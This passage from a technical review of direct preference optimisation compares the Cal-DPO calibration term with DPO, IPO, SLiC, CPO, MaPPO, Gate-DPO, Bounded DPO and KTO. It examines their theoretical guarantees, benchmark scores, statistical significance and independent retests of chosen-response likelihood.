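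| Calibration term | 4.6 |
| Whole Cal-DPO loss | 4.4 |

The logistic term is minimized at a margin of 1 because it has no β. The calibration term pulls the better response towards 5 when it wins and −5 when it loses, for an average of 2.3, and the worse response averages −2.3. For close calls, the calibration term's margin is about what RLHF would give with β doubled. For clear wins, it falls further short of RLHF's margin, since it can't exceed 1/β however large the reward gap is. So no single change to β would make Cal-DPO with fixed targets converge to π* on every pair.

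### What DPO guarantees

Under strong assumptions, DPO has the guarantee that Xiao and colleagues claim for Cal-DPO. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and unlimited comparisons link all possible responses, the DPO loss is smallest when every margin equals the reward gap divided by β. Those margins, together with the requirement that probabilities sum to one, determine π*. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that DPO and RLHF perform equally well if the policy model can represent π* and the reward model can represent the true reward.

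In this ideal case, adding the calibration term with fixed targets makes the result worse, because the answer is no longer exact. But real datasets are always far from ideal, and on them the term gives Cal-DPO some control over the level of the likelihoods.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the equivalence also requires π* to give the chosen response more probability than the rejected one in every pair. The condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, as in the earlier example of Model C.

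But the two halves of their proof assume different kinds of data. The sufficiency half assumes random Bradley-Terry labels, so the better response sometimes loses. The necessity half assumes that the same response always wins, so a wider margin always lowers DPO's loss. If the labels are random in both halves, DPO's best margin equals RLHF's whether or not the condition holds. If the same response always wins in both, DPO never stops at π*, even when the condition holds. The condition does identify when RLHF's own optimum still ranks the rejected response above the preferred one, which is a reason to question the objective or the reference model.

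The more serious conditions concern what the models can represent. Shi, Song and colleagues compare the best policy each method can reach with unlimited data:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy model can represent π*** | equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy model can't** | RLHF at least as good | depends on the models |

The experiments compared RLHF with an online version of DPO on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF did better than DPO when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen and RLHF used the true reward. When the whole policy was trained but RLHF used a weak reward model, DPO did better.

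With limited data, DPO can also need more comparisons than a reward model does. At each token, its policy has to learn how the rest of the response is likely to turn out, which depends on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities. In a two-token task where only k of d features affect part of the reward, Shi, Song and colleagues prove that a suitable reward model's error shrinks like k log(d)/n with n comparisons, while DPO's error can't shrink faster than d/n.

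Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can make a limited policy favor a worse response over the best one. Among the implicit rewards the model can express, DPO finds the one that best fits the comparisons, so the result depends on which pairs appear most often. In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference model is uniform. The policy has one parameter, which can raise the probability of the middle response only by lowering that of the best one. If nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely.

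At β = 10, the best response's probability falls from 0.333 to 0.301 under DPO, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. RLHF, with the same one-parameter policy, would raise that probability to 0.35. The calibration term doesn't help, because it fits the same comparisons with the same restricted model. Cal-DPO would lower the probability further, to 0.29, since its logistic term has no β to moderate the target margin.

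## Measured gains from calibrating DPO, IPO and SLiC

The calibration term makes chosen responses more likely, both in Xiao and colleagues' experiments and in an outside retest. The evidence that it improves a model's answers is weaker. In Xiao and colleagues' 2024 results, Cal-DPO came first in every table, though some of its leads were too small to mean much. In later comparisons by other groups, it tied with DPO on an easy task and fell behind on harder ones.

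### Benchmark scores for Zephyr-7B

Xiao and colleagues presented Cal-DPO at NeurIPS in December 2024. Their main experiment started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They trained one copy with Cal-DPO and others with other losses, all on UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, and tested each copy on seven benchmarks.

The three most informative benchmarks are GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, MATH, which has harder competition problems, and IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions, mostly about its format. The table gives scores in percent. CPO is the reference-free method with a likelihood term on the chosen response.

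| Model | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.13 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 1.36 | 10.49 |
| IPO | 27.14 | 1.25 | 11.52 |
| SLiC | 33.74 | 1.38 | 12.45 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 2.15 | 13.32 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.87 | 2.42 | 21.72 |

DPO lowered the model's GSM8K score by six points, while Cal-DPO raised it by almost seven. Xiao and colleagues suggest that calibration explains the difference. In mathematics the chosen response is very likely to be the correct answer, so a loss that lets the likelihood of that response fall should do the most harm there.

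Cal-DPO also scored highest on the other four benchmarks, which test knowledge, science and general reasoning, but by smaller margins. On two of them, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, it was the only one of six preference methods to beat the starting model, by 0.7 and 0.4 points respectively.

### How much of the lead could be chance

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, IFEval has 541 prompts and the MATH test set has 5,000 problems. Treating the two scores in each comparison as independent gives these standard errors for Cal-DPO's leads:

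| Cal-DPO's lead | Points | Standard error | Lead ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, over DPO | 13.1 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| GSM8K, over IPO | 7.7 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K, over SLiC | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| IFEval, over CPO | 8.4 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| MATH, over DPO | 1.06 | 0.27 | 3.9 |
| MATH, over CPO | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.9 |

Chance could easily produce a lead of less than two standard errors. Cal-DPO's lead over SLiC on GSM8K is 15 problems out of 1,319. Xiao and colleagues describe its lead over CPO on MATH as a relative gain of 12.5%, but that is 13 or 14 problems out of 5,000. Its leads over CPO on IFEval and over DPO and IPO on GSM8K are much too large to be sampling error.

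The models all answered the same questions, so their scores aren't independent, and the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller. Even so, the lead over SLiC is unlikely to reach two standard errors. For a lead of 15 problems to do so, the two models could differ on at most 56 problems, meaning that one solved the problem and the other didn't. Two separately trained models that each solve about a third of the problems would normally differ on more than that.

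The GSM8K scores in the first table all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,319, which confirms the size of that test. The MATH scores don't all fit a test of 5,000 problems, since CPO's 2.15% would be 107.5 correct answers. Xiao and colleagues took their benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboards, and the later leaderboard used only the 1,324 hardest MATH problems. If they used the same subset, the standard errors for MATH nearly double, and even the lead over DPO is only about two standard errors. The IFEval scores aren't whole counts out of 541 either, perhaps because they average some of the benchmark's scoring rules.

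These standard errors cover only the choice of questions. Retraining a model with a different random seed also changes its scores, and Xiao and colleagues report no repeated runs. They answered "Yes" to the conference checklist's question about error bars or other measures of significance, but their tables contain neither. All the benchmark results come from a single base model.

### Scores that the chosen likelihood can't explain

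SLiC's result casts doubt on the idea that calibration explains the GSM8K scores. The SLiC loss used here is a hinge on log ratios, which controls the level of the two likelihoods no better than DPO does. Yet SLiC scored 12 points higher than DPO on GSM8K and about the same as Cal-DPO. IPO has the same limitation, and it scored only a point below the starting model.

So much of DPO's drop must come from something other than the missing control over the level. One possible cause is the margin, which DPO keeps widening after the hinge and IPO would stop. Another is the choice of training settings for each method. Xiao and colleagues say they tuned every baseline thoroughly, but they give a search range only for Cal-DPO's β.

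SLiC was not better than DPO overall. On ARC, a set of school science questions, SLiC scored three points below the starting model and DPO scored three points above it. No single property of the loss explains how preference training changed these scores.

The IFEval result has the clearest statistical support and is also the strangest. The starting model scored only 3%, very low for a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and every preference loss at least tripled that score. IFEval mainly tests format, so a change in style could explain much of the improvement. Such a change would help users who ask for a particular format, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

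### Win rates on summaries and dialogue

Xiao and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, on two datasets of human preferences, Reddit TL;DR (summaries of forum posts) and Anthropic-HH (170,000 dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness). A 2023 version of GPT-4 compared each trained model's outputs with those of the SFT model and with the chosen responses in the data. The table gives the trained models' win rates in percent.

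| Method | TL;DR, against SFT | TL;DR, against chosen | Anthropic-HH, against SFT | Anthropic-HH, against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.22 | 57.58 | 69.32 | 59.35 |
| IPO | 72.17 | 56.51 | 63.19 | 55.12 |
| SLiC | 68.61 | 55.72 | 65.52 | 57.71 |
| CPO | 73.13 | 58.89 | 72.30 | 63.39 |
| Cal-DPO | 75.61 | 59.37 | 73.52 | 64.61 |

Cal-DPO has the highest win rate in every column, by 2 to 5 points over DPO and 0.5 to 2.5 over CPO. (Xiao and colleagues write that it beat the chosen responses at least 60% of the time, which is slightly too high for TL;DR.)

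The Cal-DPO paper doesn't report how many comparisons GPT-4 made. With 500 per method, a typical number for this kind of test, the standard error of a difference would be about 3 points. None of Cal-DPO's leads over DPO or CPO would then reach two standard errors, but its leads of 7 to 10 points over IPO and SLiC on Anthropic-HH would. Establishing the half-point lead over CPO on TL;DR would take about 84,000 comparisons per method. Cal-DPO's four leads over DPO are more convincing together than any one is alone, although they aren't independent because the same model produced both win rates on each dataset.

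DPOP and DPO+NLL also try to keep the chosen response likely. DPOP penalises any fall in that response's likelihood below the reference level, and DPO+NLL adds a supervised term. Both did worse than plain DPO on Anthropic-HH, with win rates of 57.9% and 55.3% against the chosen responses. On TL;DR, DPOP did slightly better than DPO and DPO+NLL did slightly worse. If Cal-DPO's lead is real, it must come from more than keeping the chosen response likely.

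Xiao and colleagues print several examples in which GPT-4 preferred Cal-DPO's output, and some of DPO's outputs are badly broken. One summary of a post about a disastrous date ends with the word "cough" repeated many times. Another response repeats the claim that it isn't "a good match". They sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a long loop means the model gave the repeated words nearly all the probability at each step. Squeezing could cause this, but so could excessive training, in which case a better-tuned DPO baseline might have avoided the loops. The examples were selected, so they don't show how often such loops occurred.

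### AlpacaEval 2 and film reviews

AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model to compare a model's answers to general questions with those of a fixed opponent. It reports a win rate and a length-controlled win rate, because language-model judges tend to favour longer answers. Xiao and colleagues show their results for Zephyr-7B only in a chart. Cal-DPO improved steadily during training and beat DPO and the starting model on both win rates, while DPO tended to produce longer answers.

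In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. The reward is known because they defined it as the log odds that a sentiment classifier assigns to "positive". They also measured perplexity under GPT-2, where a lower value suggests more fluent text.

| Method | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.539 | 35.47 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 0.626 | 35.05 |
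| DPO | 0.617 | 34.21 |
| DPOP | 0.632 | 35.58 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.645 | 32.31 |

Cal-DPO's improvement in reward over SFT is about a third larger than DPO's, but all the improvements are small. If the rewards are log odds, a typical continuation had odds of about 1.7 to 1 of being positive before preference training and 1.9 to 1 after Cal-DPO.

Xiao and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theory that Cal-DPO maximises reward effectively. They don't report the KL divergence from the reference model, which would have made the test stronger because a policy can often gain reward just by moving further from that model. They also don't report how each response's log ratio compares with r/β, which would have checked calibration directly since the reward is known.

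### Training curves

Xiao and colleagues' training curves are more direct evidence about likelihood displacement. Under both DPO and Cal-DPO, the log ratio of rejected responses for Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback fell throughout training and the margin grew. The log ratio of chosen responses fell below zero under DPO, but kept rising and stayed positive under Cal-DPO. The curves for Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR have the same pattern, and Xiao and colleagues report similar behaviour on Anthropic-HH and IMDb.

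The contrast appeared in three models and on four datasets, so it is more consistent than any of the benchmark leads. But it doesn't show which part of the loss is responsible, because Cal-DPO differs from DPO in both its finite target margin and its penalty on the sum of the two log ratios. Separating their effects would require a comparison with an IPO loss that has the same target margin, and Xiao and colleagues don't plot IPO's likelihoods.

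The curves also don't show that higher chosen likelihoods caused the better scores. DPO's chosen log ratios fell on all four datasets, but its outputs were still better than the SFT model's on three of them by Xiao and colleagues' measures. DPO won about 70% of comparisons on TL;DR and Anthropic-HH, and raised the reward on IMDb.

### Cal-IPO and Cal-SLiC

There is much less evidence for calibrating IPO and SLiC. Xiao and colleagues tested Cal-IPO and Cal-SLiC only on Anthropic-HH, where each scored higher than its uncalibrated original. They call the improvements significant, but they show the results only in a chart and give no exact win rates, standard errors or likelihood curves for either method. Neither method appears in the benchmark results for Zephyr-7B.

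Without calibration, IPO had a 55.1% win rate against the chosen responses and SLiC had 57.7%, compared with 64.6% for Cal-DPO, so both had plenty of room to improve. But at a small β, Cal-SLiC is nearly the same loss as Cal-DPO, so if Cal-DPO does well on this dataset, Cal-SLiC should too. Its improvement over SLiC therefore adds little independent evidence that calibration helps pairwise losses in general.

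### An outside test of the likelihoods

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) compares DPO, IPO, Cal-DPO and a new method that weakens the gradient on rejected responses that are already very unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M with each method for five epochs on 5,001 pairs from Anthropic-HH, using β = 0.1. The table gives average changes in log-probability on held-out prompts, relative to the SFT model. "Unrelated text" includes answers to other prompts and scrambled words.

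| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | 7.77 | −3.02 |

The results confirm the pattern in Xiao and colleagues' curves. Under DPO, a typical chosen response fell to about seven millionths of its original probability, while under Cal-DPO it became 2.8 times as likely. Cal-DPO also lowered the probability of unrelated text much less than DPO did. Meanwhile, DPO raised the log-probability of the model's most likely outputs by 5.85, as expected from the squeezing effect.

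IPO's row helps separate the two parts of the calibration term. Its average margin is 8.48, well above the target of 5 that the original IPO loss sets at β = 0.1, so Mouiche and Bahi may have used the version of IPO with a target of 1/β, or 10. If they did, the calibration term has the same target margin as their IPO loss and differs from it mainly in the penalty on the sum.

Cal-DPO left the chosen response 1.98 higher and the rejected one 2.69 higher than IPO did, with little change in the margin, as expected from a penalty on the sum. IPO alone achieved 85% of the improvement in the chosen response from DPO to Cal-DPO, so in this run limiting the margin mattered far more than controlling the level. Controlling the level did, however, turn a small fall in the chosen response into a small rise.

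Cal-DPO's log ratios were still far from its targets of 5 and −5. The rejected response's log ratio fell well below −5, and the chosen response's reached only a fifth of its target. The term was a useful restraint in this run, but it did not calibrate the implicit rewards as Xiao and colleagues define calibration.

The size of DPO's fall is also uncertain. In separate runs with the same model, dataset and amount of training, Mouiche and Bahi report that DPO's chosen log-probability fell by 4.84 instead of 11.90. They don't explain the discrepancy, which is more than three times the gap between IPO and Cal-DPO. The order of the three methods is plausible, but the sizes of the gaps between them may not be reliable.

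### Why DPO's fall nearly vanished on LLaMA-7B

Mouiche and Bahi repeated the DPO runs with other models and with UltraFeedback. On Anthropic-HH, the chosen log-probability fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B. The two models are about the same size, so Mouiche and Bahi conclude that scale alone doesn't determine how much probability the chosen responses lose.

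LLaMA-7B had hardly learned the preferences, though. The log-likelihood of its rejected responses fell by 0.88 on Anthropic-HH, so the margin was only 0.82, which lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to about 0.653 at β = 0.1. Qwen1.5-7B reached a margin of 4.21 and Pythia-410M one of 14.45. Chosen likelihoods often rise briefly before they decline, so LLaMA-7B's might also have fallen if training had continued. A near-zero change after so little learning isn't good evidence that the model avoids the decline.

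For the same reason, Cal-DPO had little to correct on LLaMA-7B, which makes that model a poor test of it. Rejected responses there fell by 0.43 under Cal-DPO, about half as much as under DPO. On Qwen1.5-7B, they fell by 1.07 under Cal-DPO and 10.45 under DPO. Mouiche and Bahi report Cal-DPO's effect on the chosen response only for Pythia-410M, so their retest confirms a rise in just one small model.

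They also don't compare the quality of Cal-DPO's answers with DPO's. Their judges compared each method only with its gated version, on 30 prompts.

### Outside tests of answer quality

Two other groups did test answer quality, and neither found an advantage for Cal-DPO. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Cal-DPO as a baseline for a method that treats close preference pairs differently from clear ones. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and used GPT-4.1 to judge answers to the 805 AlpacaEval 2 questions.

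| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| Cal-DPO | 4.56% | 7.45% |

Cal-DPO's raw win rate was less than half of DPO's and lower than the starting model's. It trailed DPO's by more than five standard errors, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap. DPOP and DPO+NLL did about as badly as Cal-DPO, with length-controlled win rates of 4.53% and 4.25%.

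The comparison may be unfair to Cal-DPO. Pang, Zhu and colleagues used the DPO model released publicly with *SimPO*. For Cal-DPO, they say only that they applied its loss directly, and describe no search for a good β or learning rate. Since β sets the size of Cal-DPO's targets, a value that suits DPO could easily be a bad choice for Cal-DPO. The result shows that Cal-DPO isn't a safe drop-in replacement for DPO, but it is weaker evidence of what a well-tuned version can do.

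Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on tuned versions in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared eight methods, including Cal-DPO, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each in every main setting. They wanted to find each method's best performance and remove the advantage that researchers tend to give their own method by tuning it more carefully.

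On TL;DR with Llama 3.2 3B, DPO, IPO and Cal-DPO performed almost identically. GPT-4o judged 500 summaries from each, and preferred DPO's 91.2% of the time and IPO's and Cal-DPO's 91.4%, a difference of one summary. Most of the eight methods scored above 90%, so the task was probably too easy to distinguish between them.

The methods did differ when tested with a larger model and harder questions. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. Cal-DPO won 15.2% of its comparisons, against 19.0% for DPO and 19.1% for IPO. The 95% confidence intervals for Cal-DPO and DPO don't overlap. With Mistral 7B, Cal-DPO scored below DPO and IPO on ArenaHard and on both AlpacaEval 2 measures. With Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, the methods' results were too close to separate clearly.

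Xiao and colleagues also trained a Mistral 7B derivative, Zephyr-7B-SFT, on UltraFeedback, so these results conflict fairly directly with their AlpacaEval 2 chart. Training settings may explain the conflict. Xiao and colleagues give a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the highest value in Gorbatovski and colleagues' search was 1 × 10⁻⁶. If the DPO baseline in the 2024 experiments also trained at the higher rate, it may have moved much too far from the reference model. Cal-DPO's finite targets would give it some protection from that. Calibration could then help with aggressive settings but make little difference, or even do harm, with careful ones.

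### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain Cal-DPO's lower scores differently. They divide the eight methods into two groups of four. The pairwise methods, including DPO and IPO, depend only on the margin, while the pointwise methods, including Cal-DPO, also push each response's score up or down separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise group did better on all three measures. If the methods were assigned to the groups at random, a gap this large would occur in only one of the 70 ways to split them.

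They propose that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. A model may score all the responses to one prompt higher than all the responses to another. This bias doesn't affect how the model ranks responses to either prompt, so a pairwise loss doesn't correct it. A pointwise loss trains the model to remove the bias, and also continues to adjust pairs that the model already ranks correctly. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to both rank responses and remove the bias, while on a very hard task it can't do much of either. Pointwise losses should therefore do worse than pairwise losses mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

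If they are right, the feature that makes Cal-DPO keep chosen responses likely also hurts its performance. Only the calibration term's penalty on the sum of the log ratios pushes all of a prompt's scores in one direction. A developer could test this by training the same model with and without that penalty while keeping the target margin fixed, but none of these comparisons does so. The four pointwise methods also differ from the pairwise ones in other ways, so a gap between the groups doesn't show that the penalty hurt Cal-DPO.

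Gorbatovski and colleagues also ran experiments on mathematics, where keeping the likelihood of chosen responses high should help most. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to solve problems step by step, and scored the results with checkable answers instead of a language-model judge. The pairwise methods again matched or beat the pointwise ones.

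## Other ways to keep the chosen response likely

There are many alternatives to the calibration term. Razin et al. filtered out the preference pairs that caused the problem, but most other methods change the ratio d_w/d_l, where d_w is the gradient weight that pushes the chosen response up and d_l is the one that pushes the rejected response down. In the earlier coupling example, both likelihoods fall if this ratio is below 1.25 and both rise if it is above 1.8. DPO's ratio is always 1, so both fall in that example. The ratio is easy to raise, but most of the alternatives do so without setting a target for either likelihood.

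### Extra terms on the chosen response

DPO-Positive (DPOP), the modified loss that Pal's group proposed in 2024, adds a penalty whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

L_DPOP = −log σ(β[ρ_w − ρ_l − λ max(0, −ρ_w)])

While ρ_w is positive, this is the DPO loss. Once ρ_w is negative, d_w is (1 + λ) times d_l. In the coupling example with λ = 1, the ratio d_w/d_l would be 1 while ρ_w is positive, so the chosen response would lose probability, and 2 once ρ_w is negative, so it would gain probability. Its likelihood would therefore stay near the reference level while the rejected response kept losing probability. With λ below 0.25, the penalty would only slow the chosen response's fall.

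Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, saw something similar in a toy task with four responses per prompt, where DPOP left one chosen response at almost exactly its reference probability. They correctly object that the DPOP loss can still approach zero when only the rejected response's probability falls. They also argue that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen response's probability is near zero. That may be true of the loss value, but the gradient weight jumps to its full size as soon as ρ_w drops below zero.

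A simpler option is to add a likelihood term, which is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response:

L = L_DPO − α log π_θ(y_w|x)

This adds α to d_w and leaves d_l unchanged. Cho and colleagues warn that with the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added weight is at least ten times DPO's weight. DPO's weight also shrinks as the margin grows, so the likelihood term increasingly dominates. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, this loss drove the chosen responses towards a probability of 100% and moved the policy far from the reference model. Training for so many passes would exaggerate the effect, but nothing in the loss prevents it.

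Pang and colleagues used the same settings but divided the likelihood term by the response's length, which greatly weakens it. For a 200-token solution, the added weight is 0.005 instead of 1. DPO's weight starts at 0.05, so the ratio starts at only 1.1. In the coupling example, both likelihoods would fall at first. The ratio would reach 1.25 at a margin of about 14 and pass 1.8 at about 27, after which both likelihoods would rise.

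This version has the most impressive results of any remedy here. After one round, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 73.1% on GSM8K, whether or not Pang's group had first fine-tuned it on the chosen solutions. After four rounds, each using new solutions from the latest model, it scored 81.6%. The same method raised its accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH and from 77.8% to 86.7% on the harder ARC questions. New solutions account for part of the later gains on GSM8K, since a second round raised accuracy to 78.0%, while doubling the data in the first round raised it only to 74.8%.

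CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) also has a likelihood term, but it drops the reference model. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, wanted to save the memory and time that a second model takes. Their loss is

L_CPO = −log σ(β[log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)]) − log π_θ(y_w|x)

The last term keeps the policy near the distribution of preferred responses, which is the reference model's role in DPO. With the objective as written and β = 0.1, the ratio d_w/d_l is always above 11. If the two gradients had equal lengths, this ratio would raise both likelihoods unless the cosine between the gradients was below 0.09. That fits the overshoot Chen's group observed in CPO.

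Xu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter translation model, ALMA, in ten language directions. For each sentence, they took three translations, one each from a human, GPT-4 and ALMA. They scored all three with two quality models and paired the best with the worst. The table gives average scores from one of the quality models, KIWI-XXL.

| Training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
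| None beyond ALMA | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |

In translation from English, neither half of the loss worked by itself, but the combination gained three points. Adding the likelihood term to ordinary DPO also helped significantly, so dropping the reference model isn't what made the difference. The quality model that measured the gain had also helped choose the training pairs, which could have inflated the result, but CPO scored almost as well (85.43) when only the other quality model had chosen them. Bilingual raters also preferred CPO's English translations of 400 Chinese sentences, giving them an average of 5.16 out of 6, compared with 4.86 for ALMA's.

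### Weaker pressure on the rejected response

DPO-Shift, MaPPO and Gate-DPO all use the same formula:

L = −log σ(β[ρ_w − cρ_l])

The factor c is normally below 1, and the ratio d_w/d_l is 1/c. The coupling example needs c between 0.56 and 0.8. The three methods differ in where c comes from.

Writing the bracket in terms of the level s and the margin m shows what the factor does:

ρ_w − cρ_l = (1 − c)s + ½(1 + c)m

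With c at 1, the loss doesn't depend on the overall level of the two likelihoods, as in DPO. With c below 1, raising both likelihoods by the same factor lowers the loss, and with c above 1, lowering both by the same factor lowers it. Yang and colleagues use a constant or scheduled c in DPO-Shift. When they tried 1.05 on Llama 3-8B, the model soon produced unreadable text, as one would expect from a loss that keeps falling as both responses become less likely.

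In one UltraFeedback pair, both responses are "Female." DPO's two gradients cancel on such a pair, whereas DPO-Shift raises the response's likelihood slightly. For other pairs, the effect depends on coupling. Yang and colleagues prove that, to first order, a lower factor raises the chosen likelihood relative to DPO only if the two gradients have a positive inner product. This held for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs. The lower factor also slowed the growth of the margin for 81.7% of pairs. They therefore recommend a factor close to 1, but 0.95 gives a ratio of only 1.05, which is too small to keep the chosen response likely in the coupling example. Their best MT-Bench score, 7.04 with Qwen 2-7B against 6.88 for DPO, came from raising the factor from 0.95 to 1 during training.

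*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets c separately for each pair. A reward model scores both responses on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is the difference between the scores. Training is close to ordinary DPO when the chosen response scores much higher, and trains almost only on the chosen response when the scores are nearly equal. In the paper's example, two correct answers to a question about a printer score 0.95 and 0.91, so c is 0.04.

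| Model | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −14.3 | −43.4 |
| DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 |
| MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 |

Under MaPPO, the chosen answer kept its likelihood, but the rejected answer, which is also correct, lost 278 units of log-probability. This pair's push on the rejected answer was only 4% as strong as its push on the chosen one, so most of the drop probably came from updates on other pairs, and a factor for this pair can't prevent that.

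Lan and colleagues derive the loss by multiplying the Bradley-Terry likelihood by what they call a prior probability. It isn't a proper probability, because it exceeds 1 whenever the rejected response's implicit reward is positive, so the method is better judged by its results, which are good. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MaPPO raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 32.0% to 38.2% and its ArenaHard score from 45.5 to 59.2. Adding the same factor to IPO raised its ArenaHard score from 53.0 to 64.4. These comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from the reward scores and how much from a weaker push in general. A constant factor equal to the average score gap would be the natural control.

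Gate-DPO, the method from Mouiche and Bahi, reduces c once the rejected response is already unlikely. Its factor is

g = σ(50(p − τ))

where p summarises the rejected response's token probabilities. One version uses their geometric mean with τ = 0.10. At a typical token probability of 0.2, g is 0.99 and the loss is practically DPO. At 0.05, g is 0.08 and the ratio d_w/d_l is 13. The other version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities with τ = 0.005, and its g can't go below 0.44. During each update the method treats g as a constant, so the model can't lower the loss by manipulating the gate.

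The gate shrinks the rejected response's contribution to the margin, so the logistic loss flattens later. As a useful side effect, the gradient pushes the chosen response's probability up strongly for longer. The table gives changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH.

| Method | Chosen | Unrelated text | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 | 14.81 |
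| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | −1.42 | 8.48 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +1.30 | −3.86 | 8.90 |

The percentile version never raises the ratio above 2.3, yet it completely reversed the fall, so a moderate rebalancing at the right time seems to be enough. Gate-DPO raised chosen likelihoods in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. Adding it to Cal-DPO raised the chosen response's gain from 1.03 to about 1.5. In that combination, the gate has to multiply the whole squared penalty. If it were inside the square, it would move the rejected response's target from −5 to −5/g and push that response down hardest when it most needed protection.

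### A floor under the rejected response

Bounded DPO, from Cho and colleagues, limits how much the loss can gain from a falling rejected response. It replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture, λπ_θ + (1 − λ)π_ref. In log ratios, the loss becomes

L_BDPO = −log σ(β[ρ_w − log(λ exp(ρ_l) + 1 − λ)])

With λ = 0.5, their preferred value, the second term in the bracket can't fall below log 0.5, or −0.69. Once the rejected response has lost most of its probability, the only way to lower the loss much further is to raise the probability of the chosen one. The ratio d_w/d_l is 1 + exp(−ρ_l), which starts at 2 when ρ_l = 0 and reaches 21 by ρ_l = −3.

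With this loss, the chosen response keeps at least half its reference probability as long as the pair's loss never rises above its starting value. The bracket is zero at the start of training and stays at or above zero under that condition, so ρ_w can't drop below −0.69. Cho and colleagues prove this for a dataset with one pair. On a real dataset, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises above its starting value, and the bound isn't guaranteed for those pairs.

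The drawback is a weak downward push on rejected responses. In the coupling example, the initial ratio of 2 is already too high, so the rejected response would gain probability until ρ_l reached 0.22, where the ratio is 1.8, and then stay there. Most real pairs must be less tightly coupled, since rejected likelihoods fell in Cho's training runs.

The table gives their benchmark scores for Qwen2.5 models, in percent.

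| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO has the best score in every column, but each score comes from a single run, and none of its advantages over DPO reaches two standard errors. The GSM8K score with the likelihood term is more surprising, because the term added 11 points in Pang's experiment. An earlier round of supervised fine-tuning can't easily explain the difference, since it didn't matter in Pang's experiment. However, Cho's model was 140 times smaller and learned from a stored dataset instead of its own solutions.

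### Losses that score each response separately

KTO, which Ethayarajh's group introduced in 2024, trains on single responses labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Chen and colleagues give its gradient weights as λ_w σ′(−ρ_w) and λ_l σ′(ρ_l), where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. This slope is 0.25 at a log ratio of zero, 0.10 at −2 and under 0.01 at −5. KTO's gradient therefore does almost nothing to raise a chosen response that has already lost a lot of probability, whereas the calibration term's gradient grows as the response's probability falls.

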